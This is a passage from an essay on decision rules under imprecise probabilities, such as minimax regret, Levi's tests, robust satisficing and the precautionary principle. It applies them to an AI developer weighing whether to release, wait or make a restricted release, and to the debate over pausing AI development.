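Neither of these rules compares an option with what the developer could have had instead. Minimax regret, which Savage suggested, does. The regret of an option at a given p is the gap between its expected utility and that of the best available option at the same p. The developer finds each option's largest regret,

R(f) = the largest value of [max E_p(g) − E_p(f)] for any p in C,

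where the maximum is over all available options g, and chooses the option for which R(f) is smallest. Since regret can't peak in the middle of the range, only 0.1 and 0.6 need checking.

If the developer releases now, its largest regret is 5, at p = 0.6, where waiting is worth 3 and releasing now is worth −2. The largest regret is 6.5 for the restricted release and 7.5 for waiting, both at p = 0.1, where releasing now is worth 8. The developer therefore releases now, since that option's largest regret is the smallest of the three.

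| Rule | Release now | Wait | Restricted release | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin expected utility | −2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Restricted release |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.5 | 3 | 1.75 | 1.5 | Release now |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | Restricted release |
| Minimax regret (lower is better) | 5 | 7.5 | 6.5 | Release now |
| Levi's tests, with security as lowest expected utility | −2 | 0.5 | Fails the first test | Wait |

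Maximin, minimax regret and Levi's tests all depend on how badly things could go, but each leads to a different choice. Minimax regret gives missed benefits the same weight as harm, and in this example the largest missed benefit is greater than the largest harm.

Minimax regret has one clear advantage over maximin. The contract that pays 20 if D is true makes a developer that follows maximin release now, just as it does Levi's developer. But the contract adds the same amount to every option, so it doesn't change any regrets and can't change the choice of a developer that follows minimax regret.

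The drawback is that the choice can depend on options the developer doesn't take. Suppose the developer could also rebuild the model from scratch, with a loss of 10 without D and a gain of 15 with D. Rebuilding is worth 5 at p = 0.6, so the largest regret for releasing now rises to 7. The largest regret for the restricted release is still 6.5, so the developer switches to it. Rebuilding was never a serious candidate, because its largest regret is 15.5.

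Removing an option can also reverse the order of the others. With all three original options, the restricted release has a lower maximum regret than waiting. If a regulator bans full release, the maximum regret is 1 for waiting and 1.5 for the restricted release, so the developer waits. After the same ban, a developer who follows Levi's rule switches from waiting to a restricted release.

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argues that a choice can legitimately depend on the menu in this way, because a rational person facing unknown odds aims at a robust choice, and what counts as robust depends on the context. That is plausible when a new option reveals how much the developer stood to gain, and rebuilding does show that the developer could do much better than it thought if p is high. But it is harder to see why this should favour the restricted release, which would gain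 nothing extra.

### Counting the probabilities that support an option

After expected utility has narrowed the choice to releasing now and waiting, the developer could pick the option that is best under more of the credal set. That would be releasing now, which is best across 60% of the range. Mogensen and Thorstad trace this idea to Martin Starr's domain criterion of 1966. Starr proposed choosing the option that is best under the most probability functions, because he thought that relying on a single function made a choice too sensitive to which function was used.

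With two states, the developer can measure support as a length, but with more states it needs a measure of size in several dimensions. Jansen and colleagues offer two. An option's maximal extent is the greatest distance between any two probability functions that make it best. This distance can be large even if the supporting region is thin, so they add a uniform extent, based on the largest regular shape that fits inside the region. In Seidenfeld's comparison, the first bet has a maximal extent of 0.3 and the second 0.2, and the uniform extents are half of these. Jansen and colleagues suggest that one could prefer the first bet on these grounds.

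The measure depends on the scale, however. If the developer uses the odds of D instead of its probability, the range runs from 1/9 to 3/2 and the crossing point is 2/3. Releasing now is then best over 40% of the range and waiting over 60%. Odds and probabilities carry the same information, so the developer needs a reason to measure in one rather than the other.

Splitting an option into two similar ones can also change the result. Mogensen and Thorstad compare the domain criterion to an election in which each probability function counts as one vote for the option it ranks highest, so two similar options can split the vote. Suppose the developer could also choose a full release with a light filter, worth 9.5 without D and −8.5 with D. The original release is now best over 30% of the range, the filtered release over about 33% and waiting over about 37%. The criterion therefore selects waiting,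 although one of the two full releases is best over 63% of the range.

Counting may also bring back the single probability that the developer was trying to avoid. If the share of the range measures how likely each value of p is to be correct, the developer can average over it, get p = 0.35, and maximise expected utility. Mogensen and Thorstad think there may be an answer. A probability measure applies to a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true. If, as Levi and others hold, no member of the credal set is the true one, the size of a region is not a probability. But a developer that thinks one value of p is right and doesn't know which can't use that answer.

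### Good enough across the range

Some policy analysts look for an option that does acceptably well in almost every scenario, rather than the best option. Researchers at RAND developed a method called Robust Decision Making for problems in which nobody can defend a single probability distribution. In one application that Mogensen and Thorstad describe, Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology, and both together. They used a computer search to reduce the uncertain parameters of their economic model to 1,611 plausible combinations, and varied the five parameters that mattered most. They found that the combined policy could do better than the tax alone if people's preferences differed and either the technology became cheaper at scale or people could learn about it by adopting it.

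Mogensen and Thorstad turn the approach into a rule for credal sets called robust satisficing. The developer sets a level of expected utility that counts as good enough and chooses the option that reaches that level over the largest part of the credal set. They liken this to approval voting, in which each voter may vote for every candidate she finds acceptable.

| Good enough means at least | Release now | Wait | Restricted release | Choice |
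|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% of the range | 80% | 100% | Restricted release |
| 2 | 60% | 40% | 0% | Release now |

The restricted release is acceptable at every p when the bar is 1, but never when the bar is 2, where releasing now is acceptable over the widest range. This change happens as soon as the bar passes 1.5. Waiting is not the sole winner at any level of the bar.

Under this rule, adding a similar option doesn't reduce the share of the range over which an existing option is acceptable. With the bar at 2, the release with a light filter is acceptable over 63% of the range and the original release is still acceptable over 60%, so adding the filtered release doesn't make waiting win. If the bar is fixed, the rule also satisfies Sen's property α, which Levi's tests violate.

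In practice, users of Robust Decision Making usually count an option as "good enough" if its regret is small, so the choice again depends on which other options are available. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND defend this because decision-makers want strategies that in retrospect "will not appear foolish compared to available alternatives". Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed standard, particularly for catastrophes. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the planet uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it, though the regret would then be zero.

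A fixed bar suits a developer that has an independent standard, such as a publicly promised limit on harm. Without such a standard, the developer can get either the restricted release or the full release by moving the bar slightly. Mogensen and Thorstad also concede that although approval voting improves on voting for a single favourite, other voting methods may do as well without any bar. They doubt that past decisions can settle the matter, because nobody has yet seen the long-run results of policies chosen this way.

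### Staying with the status quo

The economist Truman Bewley proposed in 1986 that a person who can't rank two options should keep what she has. She switches only if the alternative is better under every probability in her set.

A developer that has not released its model therefore keeps waiting, since neither kind of release is better than waiting at every p. With the same payoffs, a developer that had already made a restricted release would continue with it, and one that had released the model fully would leave it available. A developer would switch only from an option like the bungled release, which is worse than an ordinary release at every p.

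Keeping to the status quo requires no measure of security and no weighing of forecasts, and it saves the developer from changing course whenever someone produces a new estimate. It also explains why a person might refuse both to buy and to sell a bet over a range of prices, as Miss Julie does with the tennis bet. But it is a weak guide to what the developer ought to do, because three developers with the same evidence and aims would act differently if they started from different positions. People can also disagree about what the status quo is. If the developer has already announced a launch date, the status quo could be keeping the model unreleased or going ahead with the launch.

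### Letting the stakes decide the range

The decision theorist Brian Hill argues that the width of the credal set should depend on the importance of the decision. A person usually holds some opinions more confidently than others. She may be fairly sure that p is between 0.2 and 0.35, but completely sure only that it is between 0.1 and 0.6. On Hill's view, more important decisions require more confidence, so she should use a wider range when the stakes are higher.

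Suppose the developer considers a short trial among its own staff, with payoffs a hundredth of those for a public launch. For the trial, it can use the range from 0.2 to 0.35, and releasing to staff is better than waiting throughout that range. For the public launch, it needs the full range, which doesn't settle whether to release or wait. Under ordinary expected utility, dividing all the payoffs by a hundred would never change a decision.

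This fits the way many people treat small and large risks. It also helps when a very wide set would never settle a choice, because a developer needs the wide set only for its most serious decisions. Forecasters would have to report how confident they are as well as a range. Climate scientists already do something similar. Mogensen and Thorstad note that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses five levels of confidence, from very low to very high, alongside its scale of likelihoods.

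But the developer must still decide how much confidence each level of stakes requires. Hill's idea also only selects the set, so when the stakes are high enough to call for the full range, the developer needs another rule to choose between the options. With maximin, for example, it would make a restricted release.

### Picking arbitrarily, and planning ahead

If releasing now and waiting are both E-admissible and the developer has no further standard, it may pick arbitrarily, since its forecasts and payoffs rule out neither. But arbitrary picking is harder to defend if the developer has to plan before it knows which options it will have.

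*Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek, 2025) tests decision rules by applying them to plans of this kind. Suppose either a contract will rule out waiting (a 20% chance) or a regulator will rule out full release (an 80% chance), but not both. Which one happens has nothing to do with D. The developer must say now what it will do in each case. The odds and payoffs are invented.

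| If waiting is ruled out | If full release is ruled out | Expected utility of the plan | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted release | Restricted release | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Release now | Wait | 2 | 2 |
| Release now | Restricted release | 3.2 − 4p | 0.8 |
| Restricted release | Wait | 0.3 + 4p | 0.7 |

Once a developer that follows maximin knows which options it has, it will make a restricted release in either case. But if it applies maximin to the four plans beforehand, it chooses to release now if waiting is ruled out and to wait if full release is ruled out. It would therefore instruct its staff not to follow maximin. The same conflict arises whenever the chance that waiting will be ruled out is between about 13.3% and 30%.

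Pettigrew and colleagues use bets on Ellsberg's urn of red, black and yellow balls to demonstrate the problem. A person expects to face one of two pairs of bets, each equally likely. Whatever colour is drawn, her average payoff is £5 if she follows maximin in both pairs and £6 if she makes the opposite choices. They call a rule self-undermining if it rules out its own choices in this way, and they argue that no such rule can be correct, because it would then be irrational to choose as the correct theory of rational choice requires.

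Levi's ordered tests have the same problem. Once the developer knows its options, the tests select the restricted release in both cases. But if the developer chooses a plan beforehand, a restricted release in both cases isn't E-admissible, because releasing now in one case and waiting in the other is better at every p. The tests select this better plan because it also has the highest minimum expectation.

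E-admissibility without the security test does better, because a developer can always satisfy it both in advance and on the day by fixing on one probability in its credal set and maximising expected utility with that. But many other ways of choosing among the E-admissible options fail in advance. For example, a plan to toss a fair coin between the two remaining options is worth 1.75 at every p, which is less than 2. Pettigrew and colleagues conclude that under E-admissibility a person often has to choose as if there were one true probability that she couldn't identify, even though her judgement is indeterminate. They leave open how far this differs from letting people adopt any precise probability that the evidence allows.

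A defender of maximin or of Levi's tests could say that these rules are for choosing actions, not for choosing rules. Pettigrew and colleagues reply that decision theorists present them as applying to every choice, and that a choice between plans can have the same payoffs and probabilities as a choice between ordinary actions. The defender has a better reply, about coordination, which Pettigrew and colleagues raise themselves: the developer will face only one of the two situations. If waiting has already been ruled out, releasing now may be worth −2, and the fact that the developer would have waited had things gone differently does little to offset that loss.

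So the objection is strongest when the developer doesn't yet know its options and can still bind itself. A developer that writes a release policy at that point can secure an expected utility of 2 at every p. If it decides later using either rule, it will get 1.5.

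## Is waiting the cautious option?

Under Levi's tests, the developer in the running example waits because waiting is more secure than releasing now, both by lowest expected utility and by worst payoff. But these two measures of security agree only because the example gives waiting a single payoff if the model is dangerous. A pause can end in several ways, and some may be worse than releasing the model.

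### A rival that releases first

Suppose state D comes in two versions, each with probability p/2. In one, rivals would hold back if the developer waited, giving it time to fix the problem properly, so waiting is worth 25. In the other, a less careful rival would release a similar model first, so waiting is worth −15. These numbers are also invented. The versions describe what rivals would do if the developer waited, because what they actually do may depend on the developer's choice.

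| Option | Without D | With D, rivals would hold back | With D, a rival would release first | Expected utility | Lowest expected utility | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | −10 | −10 | 10 − 20p | −2 | −10 |
| Wait | 0 | 25 | −15 | 5p | 0.5 | −15 |
| Restricted release | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The average of 25 and −15 is 5, so every expected utility is the same as before, and releasing now and waiting are still the only E-admissible options. A developer that measures security by lowest expected utility still waits, but one that measures it by worst payoff now releases, because −10 is better than −15.

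The developer can reverse the result again by describing release in more detail. Suppose releasing a dangerous model is equally likely to lead to minor misuse (a payoff of 0) or severe misuse (−20). The average payoff is still −10, but the worst is now −20, so a developer that compares worst payoffs goes back to waiting. It could then divide the outcomes of waiting more finely and reverse the choice a third time.

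Levi leaves the choice of cases to the chooser, as part of her values. A developer could at least describe all its options in equal detail. If it listed what rivals might do during a pause, it would also list what malicious users might do after a release. This would prevent the most obvious manipulation, but the developer would still have to decide how much detail is enough.

Lowest expected utility avoids this problem if the developer knows the chances of the finer outcomes, but often it won't. Let r be the chance that a rival would release first if D is true. If D is true, waiting is worth 25 − 40r. If r could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the lowest expected utility of waiting is 0.6 × (25 − 28) = −1.8, barely above the −2 for releasing now.

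The restricted release also becomes E-admissible, provided it is worth 1.5 whatever rivals do. At p = 0.5 and r = 0.6, releasing now is worth 0, waiting 0.5 and the restricted release 1.5. The restricted release is also the most secure option by either measure, so it is now the choice under Levi's tests. The same happens whenever the range for r extends above about 0.54. So uncertainty about rivals can change the decision even if the developer learns nothing new about its own model.

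### Christiano's case for an early pause

AI researchers disagree about which version of D is more realistic. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. In November 2026, speaking as a private citizen, he called for AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft, which could take six to twelve months (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He was not asking them to withhold models they had already built.

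Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to copy most of the companies' work on algorithms. If a company later slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal its models or methods and race ahead. In the interview *Paul Christiano*, published by Patel (2026), he said that if companies built very powerful AI and then delayed deploying it, there was a good chance that someone would leak or steal it. He also doubted that companies or governments would notice in time that things were going wrong.

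Christiano therefore accepts that a rival may go first if a developer waits, and he wants a pause now partly to make that less likely later. In the running example, better security would lower r before the developer built a dangerous model. A developer that has already built the model and can't protect it has less to gain from waiting.

His argument depends on forecasts about theft, how long it would take to fix security, and how soon AI could become dangerous (he puts the risk of an AI takeover within a year at about 10%). He admits that few people share his view. But he thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one.

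### The case against stopping alone

The blogger Scott Alexander argues against unilateral pauses in *Against SURA* (2026), where SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Under his definition, quoted in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), careful companies must stop even if they expect others to race on, and their employees should resign. Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he thinks it probably won't happen, so he wants careful companies to be ready for Plan C.

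*Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) summarises a plan in which careful companies widen their lead, then agree among themselves to pause when AI is about to become really dangerous. They use the pause to make one system safe and release it just before less careful companies catch up. If they stopped now, they would lose the lead that makes the later pause possible.

The economics blogger Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, makes a similar argument. Companies can reduce risk by monitoring their models more closely or delaying when something looks dangerous, but both are expensive, and a company needs a lead and some market power to afford them. If the leaders paused, Decker expects trailing companies to catch up and everyone to take more risks. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so he thinks a pause now would waste the lead. (The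 company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he writes that his views are independent.)

Decker calls OpenAI's initial decision in 2019 not to release the language model GPT-2, which it made for fear of misuse, "rather silly" in hindsight. But one unnecessary delay doesn't show that the decision was wrong when OpenAI made it. In the running example, if a developer waits whenever p is 0.5, about half the models it holds back will turn out to be harmless, but waiting is still the better choice each time.

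Decker's main argument works only if the leader's rivals are close behind, less careful, and willing to continue when the leader stops. Christiano's evidence about security supports the claim that they are close behind, but it also weakens the case for racing. If outsiders can copy most of a company's work on algorithms, the company may also help its rivals advance as it tries to pull ahead.

A company can also pause without committing to stay paused. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading company stop its largest training runs, move the staff to safety and product work, and resume if others don't follow. In the running example, this could make a rival's release less damaging. If it raised the payoff of −15 above −10, waiting would again be more secure by both measures, with release described as in the table. Irving also disputes Alexander's view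 that companies would agree more easily to a conditional pause than to a unilateral one, because a conditional pause requires them to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about what others will do, and companies rarely make such promises.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) proposes something similar for countries. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume as slowly as it safely could if talks failed. Lifland was replying to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

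In a reply to Buterin quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander repeats that his first choice is a pause that everyone, including governments, agrees to, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. He and his critics disagree mostly about what to do if other developers refuse, and how likely they are to refuse.

A group led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday has studied whether countries could carry out such an agreement. *Is a “Hardwired Pause” of AI Possible?* (Weinberg 2026) describes the group's proposal to stop making chips that can train new frontier models and gradually replace the existing ones with chips that can only run approved models. The group concludes that a pause of at least ten years is feasible if world leaders would prefer to pause once they were confident that others were pausing too.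 This is encouraging, but it depends on rival governments having that preference.

Buterin's objection to Plan C is mainly moral. He thinks people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, and he points out that both sides in a conflict often believe they are right. The running example shows that the objection also has a practical side. Suppose every developer values its own release of a dangerous model at −10 and a rival's at −15. If they all compare worst payoffs, they all release, each so that no rival it considers less careful releases first.

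### Forecasts and values

A payoff such as −15 combines a forecast of what would happen with a judgement of how bad it would be. Two people can therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to wait, or reach the same answer for different reasons. In Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander lists four assumptions that could support SURA. Three are forecasts: that companies are very unlikely to make superintelligence safe while racing, that racing uses up valuable time, and that resignations raise awareness. The fourth is that racing to superintelligence under these conditions is wrong in itself. Someone who accepts the fourth would rule out racing before comparing payoffs, so no estimate of r would change their mind.

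Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) examines what people alive now would lose if superintelligence were delayed. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone alive will eventually die without it. In his simplest model, people have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, everyone's annual risk of death falls to about 1 in 1,400, roughly that of a healthy young adult in a rich country, and life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies. Launching therefore gives a life expectancy of (1 − P) × 1,400 years, where P is the probability of catastrophe. This is more than 40 years if P is below about 97%.

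That calculation compares launching with never launching, but with the same figures, waiting can be better than launching now. Suppose P is 20% today, so launching now gives 1,120 expected years. People who wait a year have about a 1 in 40 chance of dying first. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers P to about 18% or less, because 1 + (39/40) × 0.82 × 1,400 is also about 1,120. So if safety research is progressing quickly, even someone who cares only about people now alive should wait. Under many of the assumptions Bostrom tries, the best plan is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. The best pause is somewhat longer if death rates have already fallen by the time it begins.

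Estimates of how far AI would extend lives and how quickly research would reduce the risk are forecasts, but counting only existing people is a value judgement. Someone who also counts future generations would regard extinction as far worse, and might accept decades of delay for a small reduction in P.

Two posts on the forum LessWrong show how easily forecasts and values get mixed together. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, wolajacy (2026) argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. This value judgement counts against a pause only when combined with wolajacy's forecast that a pause would drive investors away and make development hard to restart. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks the chance of stopping for an extremely long time is low, and that stopping too little would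 do far more harm than stopping too much. Someone who shares wolajacy's values but accepts Grace's forecast could still support a pause.

Some disagreements about forecasts matter less than they appear to. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 above 50%, and Ege Erdil put it at about 20%. They still agreed on much of what to do, including that antagonising China is unwise if a global treaty may be needed.

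### The precautionary principle

People often defend waiting with the precautionary principle, which says roughly that we should avoid possible catastrophes even without proof that they will happen and when doing so means giving up large benefits. The principle could serve as a decision rule, but only if stated more precisely.

One precise version of the precautionary principle is maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst outcome. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends maximin for cases where the chooser has little or no reliable information about probabilities, cares relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and could face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. He adapts these conditions from John Rawls and adds that the threats must be realistic, so that people don't give up everything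 else to avoid far-fetched disasters.

In the running example, maximin selects the restricted release, with or without a rival, because it guarantees 1.5. Gardiner's conditions only partly support this choice. The developer doesn't know p exactly, but a range from 0.1 to 0.6 is still useful information. The developer would also have to care little about the 8.5 it could gain above the guaranteed minimum by releasing now. Bostrom's argument depends on caring a great deal about such gains, so people who accept it would reject maximin here. People therefore have to settle much of the dispute about values before they can use Gardiner's conditions to decide whether maximin is reasonable.

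The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because regulating and doing nothing both create risks. If a government delays approving a new drug, for example, it may protect patients from side effects but leave others to die of the disease. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

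The example with a rival illustrates this objection. A rule against any option that might end in catastrophe forbids both releasing now, which could lead to the −10 outcome, and waiting, which could lead to the −15 outcome. It allows the restricted release only because that option can't go badly wrong in the example, and a real developer could seldom be so sure. The objection is weaker against Gardiner's version, because maximin compares the options' worst outcomes and always selects at least one option. Sunstein himself accepts a narrower principle for catastrophic risks whose probabilities nobody can estimate.

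### Peterson's inconsistency results

Martin Peterson raised a different problem in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), proving that two precise versions of the principle conflict with other reasonable requirements on choice. Critics replied that he had assumed too much, but *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2025) proves more general versions of his results without many of those assumptions.

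The first result is that a simple version of the principle conflicts with a condition called covariance. Under this version, if one of two options is more likely to lead to catastrophe, it is unacceptable, and if both are equally likely to, neither is ruled out. Under covariance, if someone changes an option only by making a better outcome more likely and a worse one less likely, then only the improved option is acceptable in a choice between it and the original.

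Suppose each of two plans has a 10% chance of catastrophe. The first has an 8% chance of killing thousands of people and a 2% chance of killing millions, while the second has these chances reversed. The plans are otherwise the same. The precautionary principle rules out neither, because catastrophe is equally likely under both. Under covariance, only the first is acceptable. A defender of precaution can avoid this result by dropping the part of the principle about equally likely catastrophes, as Stewart acknowledges, so the result is not very damaging.

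The second result uses a weaker version of the principle, which is harder to reject. This version applies when each option has exactly one catastrophic outcome, neither catastrophe is preferable to the other, and both have a non-negligible probability. If one option is sufficiently more likely to lead to its catastrophe, that option is unacceptable when the other is available.

The conflicting condition requires only that, in at least one pair of options, the sufficiently more dangerous option is still acceptable. Both options must have the same possible outcomes, only one of which is a catastrophe, and every outcome must again have more than a negligible probability. The contradiction is nearly immediate when stated this way, but the result is still useful because it shows that a defender of the principle must hold that no benefit, however large or likely, ever makes up for a sufficiently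 greater chance of catastrophe.

Peterson's original condition was much stronger, since it required that a change in the chance of one outcome could be exactly offset by a change in the chance of another. Daniel Steel objected that nobody could work out the exact amount without being arbitrary. Thomas Boyer-Kassem objected that Peterson had assumed people could rank all outcomes, although the principle matters most when they are deeply uncertain or can't compare the values at stake. Stewart's theorems require neither exact compensation nor a complete ranking, and they allow some events to have no settled order of likelihood. They assume only that a rule permits at least one option on every menu.

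Peterson also suggested extending his results to incomparable options with the principle that if a person may choose one of two incomparable options, they may choose the other as well. A follower of Levi would reject this principle because the restricted release is incomparable with releasing now, yet when all three options in the original example are available, releasing now is E-admissible and the restricted release is not. Stewart gives an example with the same structure, and his proofs don't need Peterson's principle.

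### Caution after E-admissibility

Stewart's second theorem applies to Levi's tests because they always select at least one option. They violate Sen's property α, but the proof doesn't use it. The theorem shows only that no rule can satisfy both the condition that allows trade-offs and the general ban on the more dangerous option. Levi's tests can satisfy the first, provided suitable options exist, and give up the second.

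Suppose a rival's release would be exactly as bad as the developer's own. With D, waiting is then worth 20 if rivals would hold back and −10 if one would release first, which still averages 5. The probability of catastrophe is p if the developer releases now and p/2 if it waits. If doubling the probability counts as making catastrophe sufficiently more likely, the precautionary principle forbids releasing now when waiting is available.

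If p is between 0.1 and 0.35, releasing now has the higher expected utility throughout that range, so waiting fails Levi's first test and the developer releases despite the precautionary principle. If p is between 0.1 and 0.6, both options pass, and a developer that then compares lowest expected utilities waits, as the principle requires. Stewart suggests a rule of this kind, which applies maximin expected utility only to E-admissible options, as one way to reconcile precaution with trade-offs. He also suggests using the principle itself to choose among those options.

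The rule is consistent, but it offers less protection than many supporters of the precautionary principle want, because it never blocks a dangerous option that has the higher expected utility under every probability in the credal set. Stewart describes an alternative from Paul Bartha and colleagues, which puts avoiding catastrophe first and uses expected utility afterwards. A decision-maker who followed it and counted the −10 outcomes as catastrophes would wait in both cases, and could give up very large benefits for a small reduction in the chance of catastrophe.

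Stewart notes that some people will dislike any strict order, because they think a large enough gain in either security or expected utility should be worth some loss in the other. The running example gives them a good case against Levi's order. If the restricted release guaranteed 1.99 instead of 1.5, it would still fail the first test, even though its expected utility at p = 0.4 would be only 0.01 below that of the other two options and its security level would be far higher than theirs.

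## Waiting in order to learn

A developer that waits can still release later, when it may know more about D, so even a developer with no preference for caution has a reason to delay. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, set out this idea in 1974 for irreversible choices such as building on wild land. Someone who preserves the land can still build on it after learning what it is worth in its natural state, but building can't be undone. Building now can therefore be better than never building but worse than waiting to find out. Economists call the extra value of being able to decide later "option value".

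Waiting has option value only if release is irreversible and new evidence will arrive. A developer that could withdraw a released model with no lasting harm could release it first and learn afterwards. If nobody will know more next month than today, waiting a month leaves the developer with the same choice and loses a month of benefits.

### Paying for a test

Suppose the developer can run a perfect test for D at a cost of c, which includes the cost of the delay. If the test rules out D, the developer releases the model and gains 10. If the test confirms D, the developer waits and gains 5. The expected utility of "test, then choose" is

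10(1 − p) + 5p − c = 10 − 5p − c.

The test can be worth running even if the developer knows p exactly. At p = 0.35, a developer that had to decide at once would release, with an expected utility of 3. If it can test first, its expected utility is 5.25 after subtracting 3 for the test.

The test beats releasing now when 15p is greater than c. If p can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6, 15p is at least 1.5. So if c is less than 1.5, the test is the best option at every p in that range, and the developer needs neither agreement among its forecasters nor a rule about caution.

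If 3 is subtracted from the payoff for testing, releasing now is better when p is below 0.2 and testing is better when p is above 0.2. Both options are E-admissible, so a developer following Levi's criteria compares their security. The lower expectation is 4 for testing and −2 for releasing now, so the developer tests. Maximin and minimax regret also favour testing in this case.

| Cost of the test | E-admissible options | Choice under Levi's tests, with security as lowest expected utility |
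|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | Test | Test |
| 1.5 to 4 | Release now, test | Test |
| 4 to 6 | Release now, wait, test | Test |
| Above 6 | Release now, wait | Wait |

A developer with a single probability p would pay at most 1.5 for the test if p were 0.1, 6 if p were 0.4, and 4 if p were 0.6. A developer following Levi's rule pays up to 6, the highest of these figures. If it measures security by worst payoff instead, it pays at most 5, because a test that costs more and then confirms D leaves it with a negative payoff.

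A less reliable test is worth less. If the test detects only 80% of dangerous models but never raises a false alarm, its expected utility is 10 − 8p − c, and it is the best option throughout the range only if its cost, c, is less than 1.2. The capability evaluations that developers use can both miss dangerous models and raise false alarms, and their error rates are often unknown.

### Patents and job offers

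Economists have studied how imprecise probabilities change the best time to act, usually for people who follow maximin expected utility. Their answers seem to conflict, since imprecision makes people wait longer in one well-known model and stop waiting sooner in another.

Nishimura and Ozaki (2002), in *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty*, consider a firm that owns a patent and must build a specialised factory to use it. In an example with invented numbers, the factory costs 10 and would earn 3.5 this year. Next year it would earn 16 in a boom and 4 in a slump. If b is the probability of a boom and the firm doesn't discount the future, building now is worth 12b − 2.5. Waiting a year and building only in a boom is worth 6b.

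If the firm knows that b is 0.5, building now is worth 3.5 and waiting is worth 3, so it builds. If b can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the lowest expected values are 1.1 for building and 1.8 for waiting, so a firm that follows maximin waits. Pessimism about the boom reduces the value of building twice as fast as the value of waiting, because a firm that waits can avoid the slump.

More risk also makes the firm wait, but for a different reason. Suppose b is again known to be 0.5, but next year's profits are 18 in a boom and 2 in a slump. Building is still worth 3.5, while waiting rises to 4, because a firm that waits gains from the bigger boom and avoids the deeper slump. So risk raises the value of the patent from 3.5 to 4, whereas imprecision lowers it to 1.8.

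Nishimura and Ozaki also prove this for a patent that never expires and whose profits fluctuate continuously. The firm believes that profits grow at a rate of about μ with volatility σ, but it allows for any growth rate within κσ of μ, where κ measures the imprecision. At a discount rate of ρ, a patent in use is worth

current profit / (ρ − μ + κσ).

With a discount rate of 10%, growth of 2% and volatility of 20%, raising κ from 0 to 0.1 lowers the value of a patent in use from 12.5 to 10 times current profit. Under their formulas, the firm then builds only when annual profit reaches about 15.6% of the factory's cost, up from 14.5%.

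The same two economists, Nishimura and Ozaki, found the opposite effect on timing in a model of job search (*Search under the Knightian Uncertainty*, 2001). An unemployed worker receives one wage offer at a time and accepts the first that reaches a minimum, the reservation wage. More risk in the wage distribution raises this minimum, but less confidence about the distribution lowers it, so imprecision shortens the search.

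The results differ because an accepted wage is certain. The worker is unsure only about future offers, so pessimism lowers the value of waiting but doesn't change the value of accepting. In the patent model, the firm is still unsure about its profits after it has built the factory.

Miao and Wang (2004), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise*, bring the two results together. Imprecision lowers the value of waiting, so people act sooner if acting settles the payoff. If the payoff remains uncertain after they act, imprecision also lowers the value of acting and may delay the decision. They illustrate the first case with a project that costs 145 and is now worth 150, so investing now gives a certain gain of 5. If the project's value rises to 225 next period, investing then will gain 80, but the investor values next period's money at only a fifth of today's. With a 50% chance of a rise,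 waiting is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 80 = 8, so the investor waits. If the chance could be either 50% or 25%, the lowest value of waiting is 4, so a maximin investor invests now.

Closing a business works the same way. If a firm would receive a known sum for closing, it closes sooner when it becomes less sure about its future profits. If it is also unsure what it would receive, it may stay open longer. When both kinds of imprecision increase, the result depends on which has the larger effect.

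A model release is more like the factory than the job, because after the release the developer still doesn't know whether D holds. Imprecision about harm therefore gives a developer that follows maximin a reason to delay. A developer that could sell the model outright for a fixed price, and cared only about the money, would be more like the job seeker.

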